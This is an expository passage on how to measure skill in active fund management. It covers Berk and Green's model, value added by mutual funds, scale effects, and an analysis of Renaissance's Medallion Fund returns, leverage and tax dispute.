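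Now suppose investors at first mistake the better manager for the weaker one and give her $200 million. Her gross alpha is 4%, so her clients beat the benchmark by 3% a year after fees. Over the next few years investors notice their mistake, and the fund grows to $500 million, which brings her net alpha down to zero. Her skill hasn't changed, though it looks as if her luck has run out.

The table also shows that she earns the most from the market when she invests $300 million. She could keep the fund at that size, charge 3% and earn $9 million a year. Or she could keep the 1% fee, invest $300 million in her own ideas and put everything else in an index. The fund could then grow to $900 million before net alpha reached zero, and the fees would again be $9 million. Berk and Green prove that the two arrangements are equivalent for the manager and her clients. Most mutual funds are closer to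 the second, while Renaissance caps the size of Medallion and runs separate, larger funds for outside investors.

### What a net alpha of zero can show

In a 2022 interview on the Rational Reminder Podcast, Berk said that "net alpha is a comment on investors, not a comment on managers". When investors compete to put money into good funds, they bid away the gains, much as traders who share the same information do. So the lack of persistence in net returns does not show that managers lack skill.

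Zero net alpha does not show whether fund managers have skill. In the model, net alpha would be zero whether managers differed in skill enormously or hardly at all, so estimating the spread requires other evidence.

Berk and Green tried to infer managers' ability from investors' behavior. They set the fee at 1.5% and adjusted the average and spread of ability until simulated funds attracted money, and closed in their first years, at about the same rates as real ones. They judged the match by eye. They estimated that the average new manager had an alpha of 6.5% a year on the first dollar, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and that about 80% of managers could earn more than their fee on that dollar.

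With these numbers, a fund that beats its benchmark by 10 points after fees in its second year should grow by about 57%. One that does so in its twentieth year should grow by only about 23%, because investors already have a long record to judge it by. Real investors do react more strongly to the results of young funds. The model fits older funds less well, since their closure rates do not follow the predicted curve.

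The 6.5% figure depends on the assumption that investors judge managers correctly. If investors generally overrate managers, researchers using this method would mistake that optimism for skill. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the model is consistent with a high level of skill than that managers have it.

The model changes how to read Fama and French's estimate that skill varies by about 1.25% a year. They measured the spread of gross alpha, but in the model a manager's gross alpha equals her fee when investors judge her correctly. The spread then comes from differences in fees and from investors' mistakes, and ability could vary far more than gross alpha does.

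### Skill measured in dollars

If skill shows up in the size of a fund, we can measure it by multiplying the fund's gross alpha by its size. Berk and van Binsbergen call the result value added in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2014). A gross alpha of 1% on $10 billion is worth $100 million, while 10% on $1 million is worth only $100,000.

Their best example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years he had a gross alpha of 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five it was 0.2% a month, on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. His performance as usually measured, by alpha, fell by 90%, but the value he added rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million.

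Berk and van Binsbergen combined two databases to cover 5,974 active American share funds from 1977 to March 2011, including funds that bought foreign shares, which earlier studies had left out. They compared each fund with the mix of Vanguard index funds that most closely matched its returns, using only index funds that investors could buy at the time. The average fund added $270,000 a month, or $3.2 million a year, in 2000 dollars. This average gives more weight to funds that lasted longer, and it falls to $140,000 a month if every fund counts equally.

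They also calculated the value added by 644 index funds, including Vanguard's own.

| Position in the ranking | Active funds, value added a month | Index funds, value added a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | −$3.60 million | −$5.98 million |
| 10th percentile | −$0.59 million | −$0.47 million |
| Median | −$0.02 million | $0.00 million |
| 90th percentile | $0.75 million | $0.76 million |
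| 99th percentile | $7.82 million | $4.83 million |

The spread among active funds is poor evidence of skill alone, because index funds, which do not try to pick shares, vary almost as much. Some index funds follow indexes that Vanguard did not offer, and in a very large fund even a small gap between its return and the benchmark's is worth millions.

The evidence from later years is better. Berk and van Binsbergen ranked funds by how strongly their past results showed that they had added value, then followed them for three to ten years. The top tenth then added an average of between $1.1 million and $3.4 million a month, and beat the bottom tenth in 54% to 62% of months, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They conclude that differences in skill last for as long as ten years. However, each test averages over almost the whole period after the ranking, so a ten-year result could come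 partly from the early years.

Investors seemed to recognize the better funds. A fund's total fees, which depend mostly on its size, predicted its future value added slightly better than its past value added did. But clients still earned an average net alpha close to zero, as Berk and Green's model predicts, and funds with good records did not later earn higher net alphas than others.

### Objections to value added

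One objection is that the benchmark is too easy, because it uses the returns of Vanguard's funds after fees. An active manager who copied a Vanguard fund would appear to add value equal to Vanguard's fee. Berk and van Binsbergen reply that this manager would be providing a real service, because holding hundreds of shares costs money. When they used Vanguard's returns before fees, about 60% of the average value added remained, which they attribute to picking shares and timing the market. The top funds still tended to beat the bottom ones, but over several horizons, including five and ten years, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

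Other researchers prefer to adjust for Carhart's factors. Berk and van Binsbergen object that for much of the period, as in Buffett's case, clients could not buy a cheap fund that followed strategies based on those factors. Using the factors hardly changes their average, which is then $250,000 a month. But investors' net alpha is then clearly negative, at about −0.7% a year for the average dollar, so the evidence that competition brings it to zero depends on the choice of benchmark.

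Only 43% of active funds added value compared with their benchmarks. That seems odd if managers are skilled, since even a bad manager could buy an index. Barras, Gagliardini and Scaillet, in *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry*, argue that much of this is measurement error. If most funds add only a little value, bad luck will push many of their measured results below zero. After correcting for such errors in data on American share funds from 1975 to 2019, they estimate that 60% added value.

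Ordinary investors rarely sell short, a separate problem that DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2026) raise in *Rethinking Mutual Fund Performance*. Suppose small companies' shares earn 3% less than cash in some period, and a fund that buys them earns 2% less. The manager has beaten her benchmark by one point, but a client can gain from this only by also selling the benchmark short. A client who just holds the fund would have done better in cash. When they rule out short-selling, the share of funds with positive value added falls from 46% to 19%.

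This is a serious criticism of using value added to judge what clients gain, but a weaker one of using it to measure skill. The manager in the example chose shares that did better than the index, whether or not her clients could profit from them. DeMiguel and colleagues themselves find that estimates of managers' skill are similar with and without the restriction.

A larger problem with using value added to measure how much better some people predict than others is that it mixes skill with capacity. If a manager earns a% on the first dollar and loses b points for every $100 million, the most she can add is a² ÷ 4b million dollars a year. The manager in the earlier example has an a of 6 and a b of 1, which gives $9 million. Someone who buys large companies might have an a of only 2 but a b of 0.05, and could add $20 million. The second manager could add more value even though the first beats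 the market by a wider margin.

Barras and colleagues find that funds with the best ideas tend to have the most trouble using them on a large scale. They also find that the funds that add the most value have only slightly better skill and capacity than average. Funds that buy shares in small companies have better ideas but higher costs than funds that buy shares in large ones, and on balance they add more value.

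### Whether larger funds really do worse

Berk and Green's explanation requires returns to fall as funds grow, which is hard to test. Better managers tend to run larger funds, so large funds might do as well as small ones even if size hurts returns a lot. If investors judge managers well, size should not help them predict which funds will do better. In a 2014 working paper, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor explain that researchers looking back can still find an effect. Some managers turn out to have been worse than investors thought, so their funds were too large and did badly.

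Researchers can avoid confusing size with skill by comparing each fund only with itself at other times. But this comparison can make size look harmful even when it isn't. A fund grows after a lucky year, so it tends to be large just before its luck returns to normal and its results get worse.

*Scale and Skill in Active Management* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2015) uses a method designed to remove both problems. In data on 3,126 American share funds from 1979 to 2011, larger funds did worse, but the effect could have been due to chance. The effect of industry size was clearer. When the active fund industry as a whole was larger, any given fund did worse against its benchmark, especially if it traded often or bought shares in small companies. This makes sense if funds have similar ideas, because ten funds of $100 million that buy the same shares move prices about as much as one fund of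 $1 billion.

Other studies of fund size have had mixed results. In 2004 Joseph Chen and his co-authors found that larger funds did worse, mainly among those that bought small companies. Miguel Ferreira and his co-authors studied 27 countries and found the same in the United States but not elsewhere. Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz compared funds with almost the same record that fell on either side of a cutoff in Morningstar's star ratings. They found that the extra star attracted more money to a fund, but saw no sign that this money lowered returns. That counts against Berk and Green's explanation, unless the amounts were too small to affect returns.

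Barras and colleagues, however, find that fund size has a strong effect when they let the effect differ from fund to fund. An increase in size of one standard deviation lowers a fund's gross alpha by 1.3 percentage points a year on average, but the drop is much larger for some funds than for others. Studies that estimate a single effect for all funds may miss this.

Researchers also dispute the effect of industry size. Adams, Hayunga and Mansi (2022), in *Scale and Performance in Active Management are Not Negatively Related*, reproduced the 2015 result and traced it to 168 faulty observations out of 332,516, most often from the year 2000. Many errors arose because researchers had compared funds' past returns with the benchmarks Morningstar assigns to them now. Adams and colleagues found no effect of industry size after 2001.

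In their reply, *Diseconomies of Scale in Active Management*, Pástor, Stambaugh and colleagues (2022) found that larger fund size and larger industry size both still lowered returns when they screened for errors, changed the benchmarks, or dropped the most extreme 25% of returns. They also warned that removing influential observations from only one side biases the result.

The reply makes it less likely that a few bad numbers explain all the results, but the industry effect is still uncertain because all funds face the same industry size at any moment. The industry also grew greatly over the period, so anything else that made markets harder to beat over those years, such as faster computers or the growth of hedge funds, could look like an effect of industry size.

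### More skill but no better results

In their 2015 paper, Pástor and colleagues define a fund's skill as the gross alpha it would earn on its first dollar if no other active funds existed. By this measure, the average fund's skill rose from 0.24% a month in 1979 to 0.42% in 2011, but actual performance before fees showed no upward trend. They conclude that managers improved but that the growth of the industry canceled the benefit, an example of Mauboussin's paradox of skill.

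Since performance stayed flat, the estimated rise in skill comes largely from adding back the returns that funds are supposed to have lost as the industry grew. If the industry's growth didn't actually reduce returns, most of the estimated rise in skill is probably spurious.

But some evidence does not depend on this adjustment. Funds up to three years old beat funds more than ten years old by 0.9% a year before fees. Because both groups operated at the same time, industry growth cannot explain the gap. Pástor and colleagues think new managers are better educated or better at using new technology. New funds may also do better because they are small, or because firms start several funds privately and sell only those with good early records. This selection cannot fully explain the gap, because funds' performance keeps declining well beyond their first few years. Thomas Philippon and Ariell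 Reshef found separately that education and job complexity in finance have risen since 1980 relative to the rest of the private sector.

Estimates of the average fund's alpha on the first dollar are all well above what funds earn. Pástor and colleagues' figure for 2011 comes to about 5% a year. Barras and colleagues estimate 3% and find that 83% of funds have some skill. They also find that skill typically varies across funds by much more than this average, so the spread is at least twice Fama and French's 1.25%.

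If these estimates are right, competition and fund size hide a good deal of skill. But nobody has observed a fund that invests one dollar, or an industry with only one fund. The estimates extrapolate in a straight line from funds of ordinary size down to zero, so the true figure could be quite different if costs do not rise linearly with fund size.

### Investors who stay too long

The model is least accurate for funds that do badly for years and still keep their investors. In the model, investors who expect a fund to trail its benchmark withdraw money until it no longer does, or until the fund closes. Yet Carhart found that the worst funds went on doing badly, and most large-company funds have trailed the S&P 500 over twenty years. If a fund with no skill keeps $200 million and charges 1%, its clients pay $2 million a year, and the model doesn't explain why they stay. Some may not check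 their returns, or may face a tax bill if they sell.

Barras and colleagues estimate that 62.9% of funds have negative net alphas but that only 16.9% have no skill. Most funds with negative net alphas therefore have managers who can find good investments but who manage too much money or charge too much. Investors may overestimate these managers or may not look for cheaper funds. But they seem to learn. The average fund added $5.4 million a year in the last tenth of its recorded life, compared with $1.9 million a year over its whole life. In that last tenth, it earned more than half of what it could have earned at the ideal size.

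Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green's model accounts incorrectly for changes in a fund's size. These changes come from gains and losses on the fund's investments, as well as from clients adding or withdrawing money. He offers an alternative model in which managers claim they can predict returns from public information and investors gradually learn whether they can.

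Pástor and Stambaugh (2012) try to explain why active funds as a group have kept so much money despite their poor record. In their model, investors believe that active managers will do better once the industry shrinks, because fewer of them will be competing for the same mispricings. The industry's size changes slowly, so investors rarely see what happens at a very different size and take a long time to learn whether they are right. Rational investors could therefore keep paying for disappointing funds for decades. But inattentive investors would produce much the same record.

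## How the Medallion Fund earned its returns

In Berk and Green's model, clients keep adding money to a good fund until it no longer beats its benchmark. Renaissance prevented this by closing Medallion to outsiders and paying out most of its profits. The fund's returns are therefore better evidence of skill than those of a fund anyone can join.

James Simons, a mathematician and former Cold War code-breaker, left academia in 1978 to start the trading firm that became Renaissance. He launched Medallion in 1988 with another mathematician, James Ax.

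### The record and its sources

Renaissance does not publish Medallion's results, so most of what outsiders know comes from *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, which gives a return for each year from 1988 to 2018. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* puts the average at 66.1% a year before fees and 39.2% after. The compound growth rate before fees was slightly lower, at 63.3%, because returns that vary from year to year compound to less than their average.

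The fund did badly at first. It made 9% after fees in 1988 and lost 4% in 1989, according to the investment blog Of Dollars And Data, while the S&P 500 rose more than 16% and then more than 30%. Ax left, and Elwyn Berlekamp, a mathematician known for his work on game theory, rebuilt the entire trading system. Medallion made 55% after fees in 1990, and from then through 2018 it made at least 31.5% before fees every year.

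Medallion now charges 5% of the money invested and then 44% of the remaining profit, so

net return = (gross return − 5%) × 0.56.

In 2018 Medallion returned about 76% before fees and about 40% after them. The fund took a smaller share of profits in its early years, but its 5% fee still turned a gain of about 1% in 1989 into a 4% loss. The claim that Medallion has never had a losing year is therefore true only before fees.

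The fund has taken no new outside money since 1993 (Whyte 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*), and the firm cashed out the remaining outside investors in 2006 (Rekenthaler 2017, *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*). Since then, employees have mostly been paying the fees to their own firm, so the gross return is the better measure of what the fund earns in the market.

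No public audit supports these figures, and some of them conflict. Rekenthaler gives Medallion's 2016 return after fees as 25%, but Zuckerman gives 35.6%. Rekenthaler puts the fund's size in 2017 at $3.5 billion, while Whyte reports about $10 billion for every year from 2010 to 2018. CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2020) gives the average gross return as 69%.

Government investigations provide some independent support for Medallion's reported returns. A US Senate subcommittee found that Renaissance had routed more than $34 billion through one type of bank contract, and its executives later agreed to pay up to $7 billion to settle a dispute over tax on Medallion's gains. Neither figure confirms the return for any single year, but the executives would have had no reason to agree to such a large tax payment if the profits had not been real.

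Figures after 2018 are less reliable. Of Dollars And Data gives compound returns of 62% before fees and 37% after for 1988 to 2021, but no source for the last three years. The 62% figure and the 63.3% for the period to 2018 together imply that Medallion made between 44% and 55% a year before fees from 2019 to 2021.

### Short-term signals and thousands of positions

Renaissance began by collecting far more price data than its rivals had, some of it taken from old paper records. Its computers search this data for patterns that have tended to come before small price changes, then combine the patterns into forecasts. According to CFA Institute, the system recalculates its portfolio several times an hour. The fund holds thousands of positions at once, some of which gain if a price rises and others if it falls.

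The people who built the system did not need to know much about the companies. When Robert Mercer, later co-chief executive, was asked how the models made money, he replied that they sometimes signaled to buy Chrysler and sometimes to sell it, although Chrysler had by then merged into another company and no longer had its own shares.

Reports differ on how long Medallion holds its positions. CFA Institute says it typically holds them for days or weeks and is not a high-frequency trader. But the Senate subcommittee found that the firm made 26 to 39 million trades in a year and held many positions for only a few seconds, according to Institutional Investor's *The Secret to Medallion's Returns*. Both could be true, since Medallion may use several methods, and a fund that plans to hold 50,000 shares for a week may buy them in hundreds of small orders to avoid moving the price.

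### What being right 50.75% of the time is worth

Mercer reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades. In a statement reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, the firm similarly said that its model's predictions are profitable "only slightly more often than not", and that the model makes a large number of them to compensate.

Suppose each bet wins or loses $1. A trader who is right 50.75% of the time makes an average of 0.5075 − 0.4925 = $0.015 a bet, with a standard deviation of almost exactly $1. Over N independent bets, the expected gain is 0.015 × N and the standard deviation is √N. If we treat these gains as the return above cash, then

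yearly Sharpe ratio = 0.015 × N ÷ √N = 0.015 × √N.

With 10,000 bets a year, the trader expects to make $150, give or take $100. That is a Sharpe ratio of 1.5, and she would lose money in about one year out of 15. With a million bets, she expects to make $15,000, give or take $1,000. The ratio is then 15, and she would practically never have a losing year.

This is a special case of a formula that Richard Grinold published in 1989 and called the fundamental law of active management:

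information ratio = IC × √breadth.

The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between a manager's forecasts and the actual outcomes. For bets that win or lose the same amount, it is twice the success rate minus one, so a success rate of 50.75% gives an IC of 0.015. Breadth is the number of independent bets a year.

| Success rate | Independent bets a year | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|
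| 55% | 25 | 0.5 |
| 55% | 100 | 1.0 |
| 50.75% | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 50.75% | 1,000,000 | 15 |

The manager in the first row is right much more often than Medallion reportedly is, yet she would take 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. A trader can therefore be less accurate on each bet than another and still have a far better record. That trader's skill lies partly in finding thousands of separate things that can be predicted slightly better than chance.

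### Bets that overlap and cost money

Medallion's actual Sharpe ratio was far below 15. If cash earned about 3% a year over the period, the fund beat cash by 63 percentage points a year before fees. LeCompte gives the standard deviation of its yearly returns as 31.7%, so the ratio was about 2. At a 50.75% success rate, reaching that ratio takes about 18,000 independent bets a year, or one for every 1,500 to 2,200 of the trades the Senate subcommittee counted.

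One reason is that a single bet can take hundreds of trades. Another is that bets overlap. If each pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

Sharpe ratio = 0.015 × √N ÷ √(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a million bets and a correlation (ρ) of only 0.0001 between them, the ratio falls from 15 to 1.5. Adding more bets then hardly helps, because the ratio can never exceed 0.015 ÷ √ρ. Medallion therefore benefits from betting on some prices to rise and others to fall. If the whole market drops, gains on one group offset losses on the other, which removes the main reason for the bets to win or lose together.

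The yearly ratio may also make the fund look less reliable than it was. A standard deviation counts unusually good years as risk, and Medallion had several, including a gain of 98.5% after fees in 2000. If there was more to earn in some years than in others, the effect of luck within each year could have been much smaller than 31.7%.

Trading costs are the other complication. Suppose the fund bets $10,000 on a share that typically moves 1% while the fund holds it. Each bet wins or loses about $100, so at a 50.75% success rate the fund makes $1.50 per bet on average. If buying and selling the share costs $1, the average profit falls to 50 cents, and the Sharpe ratio from 10,000 bets falls from 1.5 to 0.5. If it costs $2, the fund loses money on average, even though its forecasts are just as good.

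The success rate may already account for these costs. The economist Arnold Kling writes in his Econlib review of Zuckerman's book that the bets worked between 50% and 51% of the time after transaction costs. If so, the forecasts in the example would have to be right about 51.25% of the time to leave $1.50 after a cost of $1. Campbell Harvey, whose studies of luck and skill we discussed earlier, told Whyte that he did not know how Medallion traded but thought its execution must be "stellar".

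The 50.75% figure also leaves out the size of wins and losses. If the average win were 10% larger than the average loss, the expected gain per bet would rise from 1.5% to 6.6% of the average loss. Harvey thinks Medallion probably makes small bets of about equal size, but nobody outside the firm can check.

### Cornell's counterexample

Bradford Cornell, an emeritus finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used Zuckerman's figures in a short December 2019 paper, "Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?" He argued that the fund is the ultimate counterexample to the efficient-market hypothesis and that nobody has adequately explained how it could earn such returns in a rational market. His calculations compare what $100 invested at the start of 1988 would have grown to by the end of 2018.

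| Investment | Final value of $100 | Compound return a year |
|---|---|---|
| American share market | $1,910 | 10.0% |
| Perfect monthly choice between shares and cash | $331,288 | 29.9% |
| Medallion before fees | $398.7 million | 63.3% |

The investor in the second row correctly predicts, before each of the 372 months, whether shares will beat Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the American government. She still ends up with less than a thousandth of Medallion's total.

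This comparison doesn't show that Medallion predicted better than a perfect forecaster. The forecaster makes one decision a month about one market, with no borrowed money, while Medallion made millions of trades and borrowed heavily. She would have made far more if she had borrowed, or if she had had the same foresight about individual shares.

Nobody could have earned the $398.7 million either, because fees would have taken most of it and the fund paid out its profits instead of reinvesting them. At the same rate, $10 million would have grown to about $40 trillion, more than all listed American companies were worth at the end of 2018.

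Cornell also tested whether the returns were a reward for risk, in which case Medallion should have risen and fallen with the market. He estimated a β of about −1.0, which means Medallion tended to do better when the market did worse. In 2008, when the S&P 500 lost 37%, it made 82% after fees. Its returns also showed no significant tendency to move with those of small companies or cheap shares.

An investment with a β of −1 works like insurance, so investors should accept a low return on it. If cash earns 3% and shares earn 8 percentage points more, then under standard theory such an investment should lose about 5% a year. Medallion's alpha was therefore even larger than its return above cash. Its β is uncertain, because Cornell had only 31 yearly returns and a few extreme years have a large effect. But β would have to be very large and positive to explain a 66% return.

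The risk of a rare disaster is harder to rule out. Some strategies make steady profits for years and then lose everything at once, and until that happens they look safer than they are. Medallion made money through the crashes of 2000 and 2008, which makes this less likely, but CFA Institute's reviewer says that Renaissance nearly failed several times.

Even if Cornell is right, how much his counterexample proves depends on the definition of "efficient". CFA Institute's reviewer calls Medallion's record a gross violation of the weak form of market efficiency, since the fund made its money from past prices and trading volumes. Kling, crediting the economist Alan Marcus, replies that markets can still be mostly efficient if pricing errors are small and brief. They could be as small as the $1.50 expected gain on a $10,000 bet, which a saver who buys a share and holds it for ten years would hardly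 notice.

### Luck and selection

Using Cornell's figures and the 3% estimate for cash, we can calculate a t-statistic for Medallion's return above cash before fees:

t = 63.1 ÷ (31.7 ÷ √31) ≈ 11.

People discuss Medallion because of its results, so its record needs to pass the higher bar for a manager picked after the results are known. For the best of 3,156 unskilled managers, that bar was a t-statistic of 4.3. If yearly returns are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that any of a million unskilled managers would match Medallion's t-statistic is about one in 500,000. After fees, Medallion's t-statistic is still about 10.

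Kling is not convinced that luck is ruled out. Like Jensen, he uses the coin-flipping argument: among thousands of speculators, one will probably beat the market every year for 10 or 15 years. But Medallion beat cash 29 years in a row, from 1990 to 2018. Even among the 225 million coin-flippers in Buffett's example, the chance that anyone would get 29 heads in a row is only about one in three. This calculation also ignores the size of Medallion's gains, which were never below 31.5%.

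Unless the figures are badly wrong, luck cannot plausibly explain the whole record. It may still have affected the size of the returns, or which of several able teams found the best signals first.

### Pay for supplying liquidity

Short-term traders can earn money by providing liquidity, which means letting others trade immediately. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy a large number of shares today, and its buying pushes the price from $100 to $100.20. A short-term trader sells to it at $100.20 and buys the shares back at $100 once the buying stops. The pension fund has paid 20 cents a share to trade immediately. Kling suggests that much of Renaissance's profit may come from providing liquidity in this way.

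Large investors' recurring need to buy and sell would help explain why profits like Medallion's can continue for decades, whereas an ordinary mispricing disappears when traders correct it. Simons said the people on the losing side were managers of global hedge funds who keep guessing the direction of French bonds, while one of his colleagues said, "It's a lot of dentists."

But supplying liquidity still requires skill. If the buyer in the example has good news about the company, the price will keep rising and the trader who sold at $100.20 will lose money. As in Kyle's model, liquidity suppliers need to judge how likely it is that an order comes from someone who knows more than they do. If they all did this equally well, competition would push their pay down to the cost of doing the work. Kling accepts that Renaissance may have earned an outsized share of what liquidity suppliers earn in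 total, and that share needs explaining.

A hedge fund consultant who spoke to Whyte also objected to Cornell's comparison, arguing that Medallion is a technology business that needs little capital and should be compared with trading firms such as Hudson River Trading, which accounted for about 5% of American share trading in 2014. A software company can also earn a very high return on its founders' investment, and nobody thinks that refutes the efficient-market hypothesis. This is a good reason not to treat 66% as a measure of how wrong prices are. But the profits are just as large, and neither Cornell nor the others Whyte interviewed could name a quantitative fund that had done as well for as long.

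### Borrowed money

Leverage partly explains how small errors became such large returns. Peter Brown, then co-chief executive, told the Senate subcommittee in 2014 that without borrowing, the firm's models "produce modest returns with very low volatility". The subcommittee found that Renaissance could borrow $17 for every dollar it invested.

If the whole fund had been leveraged 17 to 1, it would have held $18 of positions for each dollar of its own. To return 66%, those positions would have needed to earn only 3.7% a year, not counting interest on the loans, and the fund's 31.7% standard deviation would correspond to 1.8% on the positions. The fund's average leverage was probably lower, because the 17-to-1 figure describes particular contracts with banks.

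The reported numbers are roughly consistent with each other if we assume that shares typically move 3% while Medallion holds them. At a 50.75% success rate, the fund would then expect to make 0.045% of the amount it bets. To make 66% on its own money, it would have to place bets worth about 1,470 times that money each year. With $18 of positions per dollar of its own money, it would need to replace them all about every three trading days, which is close to the holding times that Zuckerman describes.

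Leverage explains the size of Medallion's returns but not their reliability, because borrowing does not improve the Sharpe ratio. Medallion's Sharpe ratio was about 2, compared with 0.79 for Berkshire Hathaway. An investor who held $18 of an index fund for each dollar of her own money would lose everything if the market fell 6%. Zuckerman told Whyte that ample, cheap leverage was an overlooked key to Medallion's success, but that the firm could get it because its returns were so consistent.

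### The basket options and the tax settlement

Much of this borrowing took place through contracts that later caused the firm a long tax dispute. They worked roughly as follows:

1. A bank, either Deutsche Bank or Barclays, bought a large basket of shares, mostly with its own money.
2. Renaissance bought an option whose value depended on the basket's profits, and its computers decided what the bank should buy and sell.
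3. If losses reached a set limit, or barrier, the contract ended and the bank had to bear any further losses.
4. After more than a year, Renaissance exercised the option and treated the profit as a long-term gain, although the trades inside the basket had lasted only days or even seconds.

Kling gives the tax rates as 39.5% on short-term gains and 20% on long-term gains. The difference, rounded to 20 points, comes to $6.8 billion on $34 billion, which is the amount the tax authorities said Simons and his colleagues had underpaid.

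Brown defended the contracts as protection against a failure of the firm's models. He told the subcommittee that many financial firms had collapsed because they relied too heavily on their models, according to Accounting Today's *Renaissance Avoided More Than $6 Billion Tax, Senators Say*. Accounting Today's *Hedge fund founder to pay IRS billions in back taxes* reports that the firm's board decided to settle in 2021 because it feared that a court might impose harsher terms. Insiders and their family and friends bore the cost, since nobody else had money in the fund.

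Tax cannot explain the returns, because Zuckerman's figures are before investors' taxes. Fox Business' *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance to pay* notes that the settlement therefore does not affect the fund's historic returns. Medallion also made 55% after fees in 1990 and more than 70% in 1994, years before the contracts in question.

Tax could still have affected returns indirectly. Kling points out that some trades might have been worthwhile for Renaissance at the lower rate but not for rivals who paid the higher one, which would have reduced competition for those trades. The contracts also increased leverage, which raised the reported returns, and left the banks with part of the risk of a disastrous loss. These arrangements made the record look somewhat better than the firm's forecasts alone would have, though they cannot have produced the forecasts.

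### Data, organization and individual talent

Kenneth French, who worked with Fama on the mutual-fund study, gave Whyte a simple explanation: "It appears that they're just better than the rest of us." But the fund has several hundred people, a large collection of data and decades of accumulated software, so it is hard to say how much of its advantage comes from individual intelligence.

CFA Institute's reviewer credits Simons's management more than his mathematics. Simons persuaded talented and often difficult people to work together, and the reviewer thinks the firm would have done worse if any one of several people with different skills had been missing. He hired scientists and generally avoided people with a finance background. Harvard D3's *Renaissance Technologies* quotes him as saying that scientists are less likely to accept a winning strategy "that might be a mere statistical fluke".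 A team that rejects more flukes has an advantage even if it is no better at finding patterns.

Renaissance has also kept its methods secret for an unusually long time. Traders who change firms usually take ideas with them, but Renaissance employees have a reason to stay because they lose the right to invest in Medallion if they leave. After Renaissance fired David Magerman for criticizing Mercer's politics, he sued, and the firm settled by letting him keep investing in the fund. Harvey thinks low staff turnover explains why Medallion's good ideas lasted so long. Under Kyle's model, ten firms with the same knowledge would have competed away most of the profit that Renaissance kept.

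Medallion kept making money after Ax and Berlekamp had left and after Simons had retired, which supports attributing its returns to the organization. The best evidence that method mattered is the change from a 4% loss in 1989 to a 55% gain in 1990, after Berlekamp rebuilt the system. Markets had not suddenly become easier to predict, and much of the firm was the same, though one good year could also have been partly luck.

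Calvello (2020) argues in *The Medallion Fund Skepticism and a Failure to Comprehend* that Cornell's puzzlement comes from assuming that investing is essentially a human activity. No person could follow thousands of positions and weigh tiny signals for each one. But other firms also have computers and mathematicians, so automation alone doesn't explain why Renaissance did so much better.

### Renaissance's funds for outsiders

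Renaissance also runs funds for outside clients, and the two best known are Renaissance Institutional Equities and Institutional Diversified Alpha. They have held much more money than Medallion and keep their positions for longer. Because the same firm runs them with access to much the same talent, comparing their returns with Medallion's is a rare way to see how far Medallion's results depend on its size and style of trading.

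| Period | Institutional Equities | Diversified Alpha | Medallion after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21.5% | 10.7% | 25% or 35.6% |
| 2018 | 8.5% | 3.2% | about 40% |
| January to July 2026 | 4.5% | 14% | not reported |
| January to October 2026 | 12.3% | 22.4% | not reported |

The 2016 figures come from Rekenthaler, with Zuckerman's higher figure for Medallion added, and the 2018 figures come from Whyte. Medallion's 76% return for 2018 is before fees, so the common comparison with the outside funds' returns makes the gap for investors look about twice as large as it was. News Anyway (2026) and Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reported the 2026 figures, citing people familiar with the funds.

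*The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (Whyte, 2020) reports that the gap between Medallion and the outside funds reached 17 to 19 percentage points in April 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic. Even Cornell found the gap "really surprising". The outside funds ended that year with heavy losses, and by the following year clients had withdrawn about $11 billion.

The outside funds' returns were not bad, though Cornell described them as "relatively mundane". Institutional Equities beat the S&P 500 by a wide margin both in 2016, when the index returned about 12%, and in 2018, when the index lost about 4%. The fund has been much less steady than Medallion. It lost about 4% in the first half of 2026, then gained 9.2% in July.

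Grinold's formula predicts a large gap between short-term and long-term performance even if the firm's forecasts are equally good at both horizons, so the gap alone doesn't show that long-term prices leave less room for skill. Suppose one fund replaces its positions every two trading days and another does so every six months. The second makes about 63 times fewer bets, so with the same information coefficient its information ratio is about eight times lower. If the first fund's ratio were 2, the second's would be 0.25, which is hard to tell from luck even after several decades.

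Medallion's limited size is the other likely cause of its high returns. Its owners pay out profits rather than reinvest them, presumably because more money would lower the fund's 40% annual return. For the same reason, the outside funds cannot simply copy Medallion's trades.

### The gap below Medallion and the room above it

Medallion is strong evidence that traders differ in skill far more than mutual-fund records suggest. With an annual return of 66% on $10 billion, it took about $6.6 billion a year from the market. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly 50 times the value added by a fund at the 99th percentile of Berk and van Binsbergen's ranking. Medallion's information ratio was about 2, while few professional managers sustain 0.5.

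These comparisons measure how much Medallion's skill earned, but not how much better its forecasts were than its rivals'. Its success rate may have been less than one percentage point above chance, and a rival whose forecasts were nearly as good might have earned almost nothing after costs. Medallion's record is therefore consistent with either a small or a large gap in forecasting ability.

Medallion's returns are little evidence of how much better a trader could do, because they would have been the same whether its forecasts were close to the best possible or far from it. Medallion was right about 50.75% of the time. If the best possible forecasts from the same data would be right 50.8% of the time, it was almost perfect. If they would be right 51.5% of the time, its edge over a coin flip could have doubled, and there was as much left to find as Renaissance had found in thirty years.

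The limit on the fund's size suggests that Renaissance could not profitably invest much more money in the signals it had, but different signals, or better forecasts of the same prices, might have allowed it to invest more. However, anyone who found them would be competing for money that comes largely from other traders, and Medallion already takes some of that money.

The firm's history shows there was headroom in its early years. In 1989 its founders might reasonably have concluded from their own results that prices were too hard to predict, but a year later they had a system that made 55%. In 2020 Harvey predicted that rivals would eventually work out the firm's algorithms. If they do, Medallion's profits will fall even if its forecasts remain as accurate, so a decline would not show that the fund had reached the limit of what anyone can predict.

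## Skill differences from day traders to high-speed trading firms

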